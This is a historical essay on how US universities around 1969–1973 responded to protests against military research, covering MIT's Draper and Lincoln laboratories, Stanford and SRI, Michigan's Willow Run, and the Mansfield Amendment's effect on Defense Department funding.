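The Instrumentation Laboratory received about $27 million a year from the Pentagon, roughly half its budget, and the Ford grant would have covered less than 4 per cent of that for a single year. The Transportation Department was a natural sponsor because the laboratory's skills suited air traffic control, but the department had just taken over a research centre that NASA was dropping and had no money for another. McElheny (1971) reported in *Can a serious, moral, pipe-smoking liberal find success and happiness heading MIT?* that Wiesner gave this explanation at a public meeting in May 1970. Lincoln's director wrote a year later that civilian agencies' research spending had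 not grown enough to make up for the cuts in defence.

MIT also tried to split the laboratory, keeping the Apollo guidance and civilian transport work and giving up the missile work. The split failed because both kinds of work depended on the same specialists. An inertial guidance system uses gyroscopes to sense how a vehicle turns and accelerometers to sense changes in its speed, then calculates its position from these measurements. The same instruments can guide a warhead or a spacecraft. Wiesner said that the Apollo group could not stay if the instrument specialists left, and that the military group could not have survived as a business on its own.

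The Instrumentation Laboratory's specialists did not want to change subject. The instruction to do so came from a university administration under pressure from people whom many of the staff regarded as enemies. The professors at the Fluid Mechanics Laboratory, by contrast, had decided for themselves to move into pollution and medicine, and then looked for sponsors.

Draper's laboratory contributed about $5 million a year in overhead to MIT's general expenses. (The $12 million that the comptroller had warned about in 1969 covered both laboratories.) Wiesner said that all the economic pressures were for keeping the laboratory, and he warned the faculty that losing it could delay salary increases. Dependence on overhead therefore cannot explain why MIT let the laboratory go, but it did make a small, civilian laboratory unattractive, since small contracts would bring in little overhead.

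Even with more money, MIT's leaders would probably not have forced the change. At the May meeting, someone asked Wiesner, a well-known opponent of multiple warheads, why MIT did not keep the laboratory and restrict its missile work. He answered that staff who believed in the work would leave and DoD would pay them to continue it elsewhere. He also said that MIT had always felt a national responsibility to keep both laboratories viable, and that he should not use his position to subvert a government policy, even one he disapproved of. His prediction about the staff was reasonable, given their petitions. But his objection to subverting policy ruled out restricting the work even if doing so would have succeeded. The radicals were therefore right to suspect that MIT would not end the missile programme, though Wiesner never hid his reasons.

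The trial also lasted only seven months, and Miller ran the laboratory for less than five of them before Johnson's announcement. The Fluid Mechanics Laboratory had needed about three years to move 65 per cent of a $600,000 budget to civilian work. A longer trial might have converted more of the missile laboratory's work, but MIT would still have needed a civilian sponsor willing to pay tens of millions of dollars a year, and it had no likely candidate.

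The protests seem to have caused the separation. MIT had twice considered giving up the laboratory and kept it, and in 1970 it had strong financial reasons to keep it again. Wiesner traced the decision to a growing feeling at MIT against taking part in the arms race. "When an activity becomes intolerable to the majority, you have to respond," he said. But divestment mainly satisfied people who thought weapons research had no place in a university, and did nothing for the radicals, who wanted the research to stop.

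### Why MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory

Albert Hill, MIT's vice-president for research, said that Lincoln did broader research that was "not so close to the hardware". Bridger adds two reasons. Lincoln was known for criticising the ABM system, while the Instrumentation Laboratory was building guidance for one of the most unpopular weapons of the day. Lincoln was also already off campus, so MIT could send its remaining classified work there. Wiesner told the faculty that May that no classified research was left on the Cambridge campus, and that Lincoln would always have to do some.

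MIT still hoped to make Lincoln more civilian. MIT's *Report of the President* (1972), which covers the academic year 1970–71, lists a few new projects. The air traffic control group grew from 10 people to 28, and civilian agencies paid for about half of its work. Other staff were developing a way to measure air pollution with lasers, and a computerised guide that helped medical aides treat patients with diabetes and high blood pressure. These projects made up a small part of the $59 million the laboratory spent that year.

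As a federal research centre, Lincoln also faced a congressional cap on its annual spending, so a new civilian programme could push it over the limit. That year the Air Force raised the limit to $84 million, well above the laboratory's budget, but Lincoln did not get the civilian money to fill the gap.

Lincoln's health and energy research grew for a while in the 1970s and then gave way to military work. In the 1980s President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative supplied about a quarter of Lincoln's budget. MIT News reported that a committee set up by MIT's president in 1986 described this share as "a major fraction" of Lincoln's programme. John Deutch, then the provost, admitted that the 1969 plan to broaden Lincoln's work "has just not worked out". He did not expect it to work soon, given the government's priorities.

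### Would keeping the laboratory have given MIT control of it?

Chomsky opposed the protesters who wanted the laboratories gone. In a memorandum to Pounds, he urged MIT to keep both and limit their work. He would have banned work on offensive military action, counter-insurgency and the development of weapons systems, while perhaps allowing research on defence and deterrence. Faculty, students and staff would judge the work together. In his published dissent, he asked for a committee that could review every contract above $50,000. SACC's students also wanted MIT to keep the laboratories, so that it could convert them. A New York Times editorial made a similar argument from outside the protest movement. It predicted that a spin-off would lead the armed services to build more laboratories of their own or give the work to aerospace companies, leaving university scientists with less influence.

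They were right about the missile work. MIT's report for 1970–71, when the laboratory was a separate division awaiting independence, records that submarines were carrying Poseidon guidance equipment on routine patrols with "completely satisfactory results". Tests continued on SABRE, a guidance system for Air Force ballistic missiles. Draper was back as the laboratory's president, and its next vice-president was to be an Air Force general who had helped run the service's missile programmes. The laboratory also had some civilian work, including a contract with the carmaker Fiat on controlling industrial processes and a project to automate hospital laboratory tests. About four of its senior staff worked full-time on clinical research.

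The laboratory spent $46 million that year, about 8 per cent less than the year before, and employed 1,714 people, about 10 per cent fewer. The protests may have had little to do with the decline, since the laboratory's space funding was falling and Johnson noted a general downturn in its field. MIT turned down offers from companies and made the laboratory an independent non-profit corporation in 1973.

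After some early staff cuts, the laboratory prospered. During the 1970s it worked on guidance for the Trident and Minuteman nuclear missiles, and later on the space shuttle, robotics and satellite navigation. The historian Stuart Leslie, whom Bridger quotes, concluded that in every way that mattered "nothing had changed except on paper".

But Lincoln's history weakens the other half of Chomsky's argument, that a university could control a laboratory it kept. MIT owned Lincoln throughout and had a standing committee to oversee it. In 1970–71 the committee met four times, and the director found the meetings "generally helpful, stimulating, and harmonious". The committee did not keep Lincoln from becoming a centre of missile defence research in the 1980s.

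Chomsky could fairly reply that MIT never tried his version, because the committee only advised the president and the administration had said it would not obstruct government policy. But a committee with a real veto would have faced the problem Wiesner described, that staff would leave to do the same work elsewhere. Chomsky himself conceded that DoD might take over Lincoln if the restrictions were too strict. How long a veto delayed a weapon would have depended on how quickly someone else could replace the laboratory. For Poseidon the delay would probably have been short, because Raytheon and General Electric already had a share of the work.

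MIT also kept many of its links with Draper's laboratory. In 1970–71, 11 students finished graduate theses there and 124 of its staff took MIT courses. After independence the laboratory stayed in its buildings beside the campus, and MIT graduate students worked there as Draper Fellows. In 2002 Chan and colleagues reported that MIT had approved no classified projects on campus since 1975. They recommended continuing that practice and forming closer relations with Draper's laboratory so that professors who needed to work with secret material could do it there.

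## Where did the work go when universities banned it?

Most of the work went to independent organisations nearby, often with the same staff and sponsor. Stanford ended classified research on its campus in April 1969, and by that autumn, 25 people from one of its laboratories had taken their contracts to SRI, the contract research institute that the university was about to sell. Other universities passed laboratories to new non-profit corporations and a public company, and a government research centre took over a computer that Illinois had designed. The bans still affected research that professors kept on campus, because DoD sometimes gave up secrecy to keep working with them.

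### Stanford's secret contracts

The argument at Stanford began in 1966, after reports of secret CIA contracts at other universities. When faculty and students asked about their own campus, the administration disclosed that the Stanford Electronics Laboratories had a CIA study on electronic communications and surveillance, as well as classified contracts from the armed services. Leslie writes that the engineers already knew about this work, but it shocked the rest of the university.

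Rambo, who ran the laboratories, told his colleagues that there was little real secrecy. Most classified work took place in the Applied Electronics Laboratory (AEL), and he said that anyone could walk into most of the building. Its guard was an unarmed man in his seventies. Rambo added that nearly all the faculty in his field and a third of the students held security clearances. He meant this to be reassuring, but it also showed how normal it had become for engineering students to need the government's approval.

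By the time a faculty committee endorsed the classified projects in September 1967, student radicals were more interested in SRI. Stanford had set it up in 1946 to do research for western industry, but commercial clients did not pay enough and the university had to advance it about $600,000. A new director then sought military contracts, and by 1965 they provided nearly two-thirds of SRI's revenue. In 1968 SRI had 1,500 professional staff and $64 million in contract revenue, compared with Stanford's 1,000 faculty and $76 million in contract revenue. Its projects included studies of land reform in Vietnam, surveillance of insurgents in Thailand, and chemical weapons.

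### The occupation and the ban

The April 3rd Movement took its demands about classified research and SRI to the trustees, found their response unacceptable, and occupied AEL on 9 April 1969. Its members opened a child care centre in one laboratory and a bookshop in another, and used the building's print shop to publish what they learned about AEL's contracts. After nine days Stanford's president, Kenneth Pitzer, threatened to suspend them, then closed the building to everyone, including its staff, for a week.

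About 8,000 people attended an outdoor rally on 18 April. They voted overwhelmingly to commend the movement for drawing attention to the research, and about half of them pledged to reoccupy AEL or force the issue in some other way if the trustees had not responded acceptably by mid-May. Joseph Pettit, the dean of engineering, tried to prevent stricter rules by announcing that his school would accept no more classified contracts and would end its existing ones as fast as it could. This did not satisfy the critics. On 24 April the academic senate passed guidelines that effectively banned classified research on campus, in a mood that Rambo called "near hysteria".

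The occupation was probably the main reason the ban came when it did. Stanford had known about the secret contracts for three years, and a faculty committee had reviewed them closely and approved them. The war had become much less popular since then, and the faculty was already debating the contracts again, so a ban might have come later without the occupation. But the senate acted within a week of the occupation's end, while thousands of people were threatening another.

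The movement's leaders wanted more than a ban. They had appointed their own review board and written their own research guidelines, which were printed inside the occupied building and are reproduced in Altenberg's *A3M (April Third Movement), Stanford University*. In them, they called for Stanford and SRI to become a centre of research for peaceful purposes. The senate's rules dealt only with secrecy on campus.

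### What moved, and what stayed under another label

The Stanford Electronics Laboratories held about $2 million in classified contracts that broke the new rules. By the autumn, the Systems Techniques Laboratory had closed. Twenty-five of its staff went to nearby SRI and took $800,000 in contracts with them, along with $300,000 in overhead that Stanford would otherwise have received. Six others went into business for themselves. If the $800,000 was part of the $2 million, about 40 per cent of that classified work, by value, moved to SRI within months.

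The protesters had expected something like this. A3M Reunion, an online archive of the movement's papers, lists an undated flyer suggesting that AEL's faculty might consult for SRI if Stanford cut ties with it.

DoD declassified some of the remaining Stanford contracts, according to the Michigan Daily's *Research proposal* (1971), written when Michigan was considering a similar ban. Some of these projects did not change at all because, as Pentagon officials admitted, the classification system was rather arbitrary and many projects did not need secrecy. In other cases, DoD removed the sensitive part of the work and usually paid less for the rest.

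Professors could now publish work that they previously couldn't, but its military purpose was the same. Contracts that lost their sensitive parts did change in content, though DoD could buy those parts elsewhere.

### The three options for SRI

In October 1968 Stanford's acting president, Robert Glaser, had appointed a committee of faculty and students to decide what the university should do about SRI. Its members could not agree, and the trustees had three options in front of them by the spring:

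- **Sale with restrictions.** Most of the committee wanted SRI to buy itself from Stanford, under covenants that would bar it from chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research.
- **Unrestricted sale.** Some members thought these covenants too "hazy" to enforce. They wanted Stanford to get the best price it could and spend the money where it would do the most good.
- **University control.** A radical minority wanted Stanford to take charge of SRI and convert it to socially useful work. They argued that selling it, with or without covenants, would leave the research itself untouched.

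Two committee members, Bauer and Cleaver, published a dissent explaining why they had stopped looking for a compromise. They thought the committee had spent six months comparing the costs and benefits of legal arrangements, which in their view assumed that students and faculty had no basic conflict of interest with the businessmen who sat as trustees. Their history of SRI also showed that the trustees had power over it, since they elected its directors every year and could dissolve it at any time. David Packard, the electronics manufacturer, became a director in 1958 and was deputy secretary of defence by the time of the occupation.

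SRI's staff were a serious obstacle to university control. They resented the idea of an oversight committee, and a poll found little sympathy for any restrictions on contracts and considerable support for leaving Stanford. At least one employee disagreed. A3M Reunion lists a letter from a "concerned" staff member telling SRI's president, Charles Anderson, that the students deserved respect and that Stanford should keep SRI under new guidelines. The movement invited SRI employees to lunch in a park to look for common ground. But it also handed out the telephone numbers of 19 employees and urged people to tie up their lines with repeated calls, which is unlikely to have won much support among the staff.

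On 13 May the trustees chose to sell SRI without restrictions. They said that special restraints or forced reform would cripple a first-rate research organisation. They also said that SRI's staff strongly opposed a merger, and that it would commit Stanford to applied contract research on a scale "completely foreign" to their idea of a university. They hoped that SRI would choose to do more social research once it was independent.

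The staff's hostility made the trustees' prediction about forced reform plausible, and MIT's leaders gave a similar reason a year later for giving up their missile laboratory. The argument about the proper work of a university is weaker, because Stanford had owned SRI for over 20 years without merging with it. The trustees could have kept that arrangement and used their power over the board to rule out, for example, work on chemical weapons. Neither the cost nor the staff's feelings explain why they did not try even this. Many of them were businessmen who probably saw nothing wrong with most of SRI's work.

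The movement strongly opposed the sale. It circulated an account of what happened to war research when Cornell sold its aeronautical laboratory, and it planned an advertisement in the Wall Street Journal to warn investors that SRI was a bad risk. After the trustees' decision, students blocked the entrance to an SRI annex that housed its counterinsurgency work. Police drove them back with clubs and tear gas and arrested 16 people. SRI closed the annex that autumn, which removed a convenient target but did not necessarily end the contracts.

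The trustees published the terms in January 1970. SRI would pay Stanford 1 per cent of its gross operating revenue each year, up to $25 million in total. SRI's revenue in 1969 was $58 million, so at that rate the payments would have taken about 43 years. Stanford gave up control of SRI's research but would receive more each year if SRI's business, including its military business, grew.

SRI did well on its own. In 1969 it had helped create the first link of what became the internet, and it later developed Siri, the voice assistant that Apple acquired. By 2017 it had more than 2,100 employees at 19 sites, according to IEEE-USA InSight.

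### Laboratories that left whole

Michigan's Willow Run Laboratories, near Ypsilanti, developed infrared sensors and radar that could detect vehicles and people from the air. The university already banned research whose specific purpose was to kill or incapacitate people, but the ban covered only weapons themselves and allowed work on sensors and radar that made them more effective. When the faculty assembly proposed a stricter policy on classified research, the university's president, Robben Fleming, looked for a way to separate from Willow Run, which accounted for 88 per cent of Michigan's classified projects. An earlier plan to hand the laboratories to the Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research organisation, had collapsed because of a change in tax law. Fleming's decision was a response to the laboratories' finances as well as to the protests.

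At the start of 1973 Willow Run became an independent non-profit corporation, the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan (ERIM). Its president, William Brown, had looked forward to the change, complaining that university committees took so long to review projects that the laboratories lost contracts. In *Willow Run War Labs Seek County Aid*, an article in the radical Ann Arbor Sun, Brown said that the research budget had grown from $7.2 million in the last year at the university to $9.5 million, and that the share of military work was about the same. The budget had grown even after allowing for the high inflation of the early 1970s.

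They also gained a civilian reputation. ERIM's infrared scanners went into a satellite that surveyed crops, water and soil. NASA and other civilian agencies paid for that work, but more than half of ERIM's income still came from classified military contracts. According to Michigan Tech Research Institute's *History*, ERIM eventually had about 750 technical staff and $75 million a year in revenue. In 1997 it moved its classified projects into a company that defence contractors later absorbed. Some of its scientists returned to non-profit work because they preferred it, and their group became part of another public university, Michigan Tech, in 2006.

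Columbia's Electronics Research Laboratories, which worked on radar, left the university in 1967 and became the Riverside Research Institute. Students did not occupy Columbia's buildings until April 1968, so that protest cannot have caused the separation, although people were already criticising secret research on campuses in 1967. Riverside Research is still an independent non-profit that mainly serves the DoD and the intelligence agencies, as its *Nonprofit Advantage* explains.

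Cornell took longer to get rid of its aeronautical laboratory in Buffalo. It agreed to sell the laboratory to a company called EDP Technology, but a lawsuit then sought to permanently block its sale to EDP or anyone else. In 1972 Cornell instead turned the laboratory into a company named Calspan and sold shares to the public. According to Calspan's own history, the university at first kept a majority of the stock. Calspan continued aerospace research and added commercial work, such as testing tyres for manufacturers and racing teams.

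Some universities refused individual contracts. New York University declined to renew a $44,000 DoD contract to evaluate chemical warfare systems, according to *Scholars and Secrecy*, an article from the time. Such a refusal could end a project on one campus, but DoD could still offer the work elsewhere.

### Wisconsin's mathematicians and the Illinois computer

The Army Mathematics Research Center at Wisconsin never left the university. The Army paid it $1.3 million a year, about 43 per cent of the Army's spending on university mathematics. Protesters had campaigned against it since 1967. In August 1970 four men bombed the building that housed it and killed a physics researcher, Robert Fassnacht, who had nothing to do with the centre.

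The bombing ended large protests against the centre, and the university blamed the whole antiwar movement for encouraging such acts. The centre dropped "Army" from its name and in January 1971 moved into a new 14-storey office block. University of Wisconsin's *WARF Building* (2017) lists the departments of rural sociology and educational administration among the other first tenants. The centre applied to NSF for civilian money, but NSF said it had none to spare, so the Army continued to fund the centre.

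The local members of Science for the People concluded that demanding that the centre move off campus had been a mistake. *Calculus for Conquest* (1973) explained that many students and professors had supported the demand because they wanted to purify the university, and cared much less about hindering the Army. The group called instead for a "People's Math Research Center", run by its workers and local residents, which would study problems such as urban transport. It admitted that it had done little to promote the idea.

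People disagreed about how much the centre helped the military. In Peace Magazine's *Mathematicians Challenge Military Funding*, the mathematician Chandler Davis recalled that many colleagues spent a semester there on research they were already doing, without doing any weapons work. But Science for the People found that the permanent staff all had clearances and often visited Army arsenals. Both accounts are probably right, because Davis was describing the visiting researchers, of whom there were 37, and Science for the People was describing the nine permanent staff. Whatever the visitors worked on, they gave the Army contacts in fields it might need later. The centre closed in 1987. By then the Army was paying for a new mathematics centre at Cornell, which had given up its own military laboratory 15 years earlier.

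Engineers at the University of Illinois designed ILLIAC IV, an experimental computer that used 64 processors at once and was one of the most powerful in the world. In 1970 it became known that the Department of Defense would have two-thirds of the computer's time. Protests followed, during a violent spring in which someone firebombed an officer training lounge and the authorities called in the National Guard to enforce a curfew. The University of Illinois Archives' *The Birth of the Computer Age at Illinois* says the protests led to the computer being moved to Ames, a NASA research centre in California. The Computer History Museum's *Parallel Processing* also says that it went to California in 1971 to avoid turmoil on campuses.

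John Day, a network engineer, thought that moving ILLIAC IV to Ames had backfired. In a message to an internet history mailing list, Day (2012) wrote that people had feared the machine would do classified research, but that the building at Illinois could not have been made secure enough for it. Ames could secure the machine, and used it for classified work. This is one engineer's recollection four decades later, but it fits the general pattern. Secret work was awkward on a campus because of features such as open buildings and students coming and going, which a government site did not have.

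Illinois also lost the research that grew up around ILLIAC IV. Hans Mark, who directed Ames at the time, told ASK Magazine (2013) that taking on the computer was the biggest programme risk of his tenure because nobody knew how to program it. Ames assembled a group of specialists to work out how. The protesters had wanted to keep the military from using a university's computer, and one result was that a federal laboratory gained this expertise instead of Illinois.

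### What the bans achieved

Whether work moved depended a great deal on who did it. Only seven of Willow Run's 119 professional employees were professors. The others had no reason to stay with the university, and their contracts could go with them. Michigan's two smaller electronics laboratories, Cooley and the Radiation Laboratory, belonged to an academic department, and the university paid most of their staff from its general funds. Observers expected these laboratories to adapt to whatever policy the university chose. They had only four contracts that produced classified results, together worth about $336,000, and the dean of engineering had already persuaded DoD to declassify several projects. He could not do this for devices that protect aircraft and missiles from attack, because publishing their radio frequencies would help an enemy defeat the devices.

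Professors had some bargaining power with DoD. Earl Cilley, Stanford's research director, said in 1971 that hostility at leading universities made some defence agencies hesitate to pay for even unclassified research there, but that the agencies were beginning to realise they could not do without the best researchers. If DoD wanted a professor who wanted to stay at Stanford, it had to accept Stanford's rules. It faced no such pressure from an engineer who was willing to move to SRI.

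The ban at Stanford also lasted. A newspaper reported in October 1969 that the university might lift it, but a related rule was still in force in 1995, when the faculty senate made an exception for companies. Stanford University News Service's *Faculty Senate allows proprietary research at SLAC* reports that the senate reversed a 26-year-old policy by letting industrial researchers do confidential work at the university's particle accelerator centre, provided that no Stanford students or faculty took part.

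This separation was weaker at Michigan. A university vice-president had promised that Willow Run's departure would be a "real separation", but by Brown's estimate, between 50 and 100 graduate students, most of them from the university, later worked as consultants for ERIM. Students could avoid military research more easily than before, but they could still get the work if they wanted it.

Openly published research could also hide its military purpose. *Military Research*, another Ann Arbor Sun article, reported that most of the military work left on Michigan's campus was theoretical and unclassified, and that the professors published their results. But a researcher with one classified contract could read secret documents on many subjects, learn what problems the military had, and design unclassified projects to solve them without mentioning the purpose. One aerospace engineering professor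 said his work on explosions was classified only so that he could read such documents. At Wisconsin, the centre's director rewrote a paper about whether underground targets would survive an attack as one about ant hills and thrown rocks, so anyone could read it without learning why the Army wanted it.

The Ann Arbor Sun also reported that Michigan's DoD funding had fallen from $12 million a year in the mid-1960s to $3.5 million in fiscal 1974, and gave the protests much of the credit. But much of the drop was only a change in bookkeeping, because at least $3.6 million a year in military funding that had gone to Willow Run was now going to ERIM.

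The table compares what happened to the work in each case.

| Case | What the university did | Where the work went | Did the research stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's classified contracts | Banned classified research, April 1969 | SRI took 25 staff and $800,000 in contracts; six people started businesses | Mostly not; DoD declassified some projects and cut the sensitive part from others |
| SRI | Voted in May 1969 to sell it without restrictions | Independent non-profit | No |
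| Michigan's Willow Run Laboratories | Separated from them at the start of 1973 | ERIM, a new non-profit | No; the budget grew |
| Columbia's Electronics Research Laboratories | Separated from them in 1967 | Riverside Research Institute | No |
| Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory | Sold shares to the public in 1972 | Calspan, a company | No |
| Wisconsin's Army Mathematics Research Center | Renamed it and moved it to another building by January 1971 | Stayed at the university | No; it closed in 1987 |
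| ILLIAC IV | Gave up the computer in 1971 | NASA's Ames centre | No; it reportedly took on classified work |

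## Did protest cause Congress to cut military funding of universities?

Campus protest probably helped to reduce DoD's funding of universities, but mostly in indirect ways that are hard to measure. The funding had fallen by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. Gross and colleagues attribute the fall to "political pressures", which could include pressure from both protesters and Congress. Congress's best-known step was the Mansfield Amendment of November 1969, but the armed services cancelled only $2.2 million of planned research when they applied it. Ordinary budget cuts removed far more that year, and DoD's spending on basic research had peaked before most of the protests began.

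### What Mansfield wanted

The amendment was one sentence in a law that authorised weapons purchases. Section 203 of U.S. *Public Law 91-121* (1969) barred DoD from paying for any research project that lacked "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

Its sponsor, Mike Mansfield, was the Democratic majority leader in the Senate. According to Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research*, he calculated that DoD was about to spend $311 million a year on the kind of basic research universities do, while NSF would spend $277 million. He did not think scientists should depend on the military for as much money as they got from the civilian agency. He suggested cutting DoD's academic research to 25 per cent of NSF's by the end of fiscal 1971, which on his figures would have left about $69 million. Congress could then give NSF more money or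 let the total shrink, which he said "would not be a national calamity". The magazine did not report campus protests among his reasons.

John Foster, DoD's director of research and engineering, replied that Mansfield's figure included a good deal of applied research, much of it classified. He also argued that NSF could not simply take over, because DoD's research officers kept in touch with the scientists they funded, so they heard about results early and could change the programme in response. NSF would have to attend military briefings and visit military laboratories to do the same, and otherwise it would be an "unnecessary and ineffective middleman". Foster added that moving the work out of universities within a few years would produce worse research at a higher cost. He made a good case for letting DoD fund the university research it needed, but Mansfield was asking DoD to show which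 projects those were.

At first Foster's office told Senator William Fulbright that the amendment would require no new kind of review because DoD already supported only relevant work. Mansfield was angry and said that Congress did not "attempt to enact futile gestures". David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, then ordered a written justification for every project.

Some physicists welcomed the prospect of less military influence. Others worried that they would have to call their work militarily relevant to keep their funding, and then explain this to students who had heard them describe it as pure science.

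### How DoD applied the test

GAO found that DoD gave its reviewers no criteria for a "direct and apparent" relationship, and an official in Foster's office thought there should be no criteria. Each reviewer had to decide how remote from a weapon a project could be and still qualify. Donald MacArthur, one of Foster's deputies, told Physics Today that it was very difficult to connect a project to a specific military function in one step, but that he could do it in three.

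Six Navy officials reviewed each project in turn, and each could overrule the one before. Of the 200 general physics projects that GAO looked at, the first two officials, who worked directly on the programmes, rejected five, but 47 were eventually rejected. The Air Force's panels rejected 82 projects across all fields, and more senior reviewers raised the number to 202. A civilian official then reinstated 73 astronomy projects because he thought they might help with communications and surveillance. The Air Force ended up with 151 rejections.

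The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a DoD agency that funded long-range work, passed all its projects. Its director said the agency had already steered its research towards military needs in 1967 and 1968. GAO had doubts about several of the projects, including a $9.6 million programme to develop computer methods for behavioural scientists.

| Reviewer | Projects reviewed | Projects rejected | Fiscal 1970 money in rejected projects |
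|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | $3.9 million |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | None |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | None |

Altogether the services rejected 434 of about 6,600 projects, or 6.5 per cent. Only 220 of these had fiscal 1970 money, totaling $8.8 million, or about 2 per cent of DoD's basic research funds that year. Most of the $8.8 million was for projects that DoD had already funded or for work in its own laboratories, so the services cancelled only $2.2 million.

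The amount for a single year understates the effect, because DoD usually paid for projects in instalments over many years. The Air Force had already spent nearly $19 million on 72 of the projects it rejected, and would probably have kept funding many of them. The Navy also decided in April 1970 to end its programmes in fundamental physics and elementary particles. But Mansfield had hoped to remove about $240 million a year.

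Reviewers mostly rejected projects that civilian agencies could have funded or that were too far from any practical use. The Air Force dropped 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects, on which it had spent $12 million. It also dropped a rabies vaccine project whose lead scientist had money from the National Institutes of Health as well, and a study of how to keep aircraft from hitting migrating swans. It decided that a study of violent social protest was a matter for the State Department.

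The low rejection rate could mean that DoD's research was relevant all along, as Foster claimed, or that reviewers found military reasons for work they wanted to keep. GAO's interviews suggest that reviewers could easily have done this, since service officials said that nearly any project could count as relevant "by use of the proper phrases".

### What the Stanford students found

The Stanford graduate students who compared professors' and sponsors' descriptions of DoD contracts were in effect testing Foster's claim. According to Leslie, they did this for a course on sponsored research, part of a programme of student-initiated workshops that began in October 1969. They examined 111 contracts running on 9 February 1971, of which 96 were for research, worth $12.6 million, and 15 were for development, worth $1.5 million. Most had started before the amendment, and the students concluded that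 these contracts already met its test. In their view, the amendment had hardly changed what DoD paid for at Stanford.

They attributed this to how DoD chose projects. DoD received four to ten proposals for each one it could fund. A proposal had to satisfy both outside scientists, who judged its merit, and military laboratories, which judged whether it would help them. DoD therefore had no need to tell professors what to study.

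One professor studied amorphous semiconductors, materials whose atoms do not form a regular crystal. The Army's description of his contract linked the work to night-vision devices, but he said there was "absolutely no connection" between the two. The Army official who monitored the contract stood by the description, though he said officials wrote these statements because Congress wanted to see evidence of relevance. The students accepted that the statements recorded reasons the Army already had.

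The survey is weaker evidence about the amendment than it seems. The students relied partly on descriptions that officials had written to satisfy Congress, and DoD conceded that there was some truth in the charge that the amendment had provoked the differences between the two accounts. The students also looked only at contracts still running in 1971, after the services had had a year to drop others. Stanford's military work was mostly in electronics and engineering, where military uses are easier to find than in pure mathematics. However, the students also matched all but six of the research contracts to DoD's lists of research objectives.

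The students and Foster agreed that DoD bought research because it expected to use it, while the professors disagreed. If the students were right, the amendment was a poor way to stop weapons research. It made DoD give up studies of rabies and tooth decay but let it keep funding the work on helicopters and radar that protesters objected to.

### How much did NSF take over?

Mansfield had hoped that NSF would fund good projects that DoD dropped, but Congress set up no procedure for transferring them. A Physics Today editorial warned in February 1970 that Mansfield's timetable left too little time to transfer the money. NSF's director, William McElroy, told Physics Today that he had asked for $10 million for new proposals in fiscal 1971. He expected some of them to come from researchers who had lost support from NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission.

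By April 1971 the problem was much larger. Physics Today reported estimates that agencies other than NSF were dropping projects worth $80 million to $90 million. NSF had budgeted $40 million in response, enough to cover at most half of them. NSF's annual report (NSF (1971)) acknowledged that some of its extra research money merely replaced support that other agencies had withdrawn. These figures combine DoD's projects with those of NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission, so they can't be used to work out how many of the 434 rejected projects survived.

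NSF also asked for $12.8 million to take over 12 university laboratories from ARPA, and $1.8 million for the National Magnet Laboratory at MIT, which the Air Force was dropping. The ARPA laboratories would cost NSF more than the $8.8 million in all the projects that had failed the review. ARPA had declared all its projects relevant a year earlier, so failing the review was not why it gave up these laboratories. It may still have seen the amendment as a reason to let them go.

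### Congress loosens the rule

The strict test applied to only one year's money. In October 1970, section 204 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970) replaced it with a requirement that a project have, in the opinion of the secretary of defence, "a potential relationship to a military function or operation". The next section declared that the government should spend more on basic research and distribute a larger share of that money through NSF, but provided no funds.

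Mansfield told Physics Today (1971) that the new wording was worse than no amendment because it let DoD alone decide which research would benefit it. He promised to keep fighting. The looser rule lasted, and in 1988 Congress added it to the permanent U.S. Code (2021).

### When the money fell

DoD's spending on basic research peaked in 1965–66, according to Science for the People, and fell by nearly half in real terms by the mid-1970s. The decline therefore seems to have started while the campus movement was still small. DoD's research budget dropped from about $404 million in fiscal 1967 to about $362 million a year later, although officials said most of that drop came from a change in how far ahead they funded contracts.

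The cuts became serious in fiscal 1970, when DoD had to reduce its budget for basic and applied research by 13 to 15 per cent. MacArthur expected the amendment to remove less than this, and the services' review showed he was right. Congress also stopped DoD from starting any new work under Project Themis, a programme to build up research at universities that had received little defence money.

President Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, said in Physics Today's *DuBridge, McElroy, Daddario Comment on Budget Prospects* that DoD's university research budget for 1970 was about $20 million lower than for 1969 "because of congressional action". That cut was about 7 per cent of the $279 million DoD committed to universities in 1969. Even if all the $2.2 million the services cancelled under the amendment had been meant for universities, it would explain only about a ninth of the reduction.

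DoD's university funding kept falling after Congress loosened the rule. From about 1976, DoD increased its support for university research by nearly 70 per cent in three years, even though the amendment's looser wording was still in force. During this period Gamota, the DoD research director, travelled the country assuring academics that the amendment did not stop DoD from paying for basic research. DoD's spending at universities evidently depended much more on its budget and priorities than on the wording of the law.

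### Budgets, distrust and protest

A general shortage of money explains much of the early reduction. NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission, which the amendment did not cover, also planned to cut university research in fiscal 1971. Research was competing with the war for the defence budget too, but this is a weaker explanation for the years after 1970, when American troops were leaving Vietnam.

A general shortage of money also cannot explain why DoD cut so much more than other agencies. Its share of federal research money at universities fell from 19 per cent in 1969 to 8 per cent in 1975, whereas proportional cuts by every agency would have left the share unchanged. DoD also planned to increase its total research spending from $1,472 million to $1,625 million, according to the budget that Physics Today described in April 1971. By then, its lower spending at universities was at least partly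 a choice.

DoD had some reasons of its own for this choice. In 1966 it published Project Hindsight, a study that traced improvements in weapons systems to the research behind them. Very few of these improvements came from research done without a practical aim. The study also concluded that research funded by DoD or the defence industry had produced usable advances much more efficiently than research funded by others.

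Hindsight's date fits the peak in basic research spending, and its findings gave officials an argument for favouring applied work. But the study also supported Foster's view that DoD should pay for its own research instead of relying on NSF. He was still defending university research in 1969. Hindsight probably made university grants easier to cut when money was short, but the evidence that it caused any particular cut is circumstantial.

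Congress's distrust of DoD went beyond Mansfield's concern about universities. The law that contained his amendment also ordered studies of defence contractors' profits and the cost of aircraft carriers, and it required twice-yearly reports on spending on chemical and biological weapons. The protesters had helped make the war unpopular, which probably made it easier for senators to challenge the Pentagon. But many senators would have worried about waste and weapons costs without any campus protest.

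Congress was not trying to please the protesters. A law signed one day before Mansfield's amendment required universities to withhold NSF support for two years from students or employees who seriously disrupted a campus by defying its rules. Anger at the protests may have made some members happier to see universities lose money, in which case protest contributed to the cuts through a backlash.

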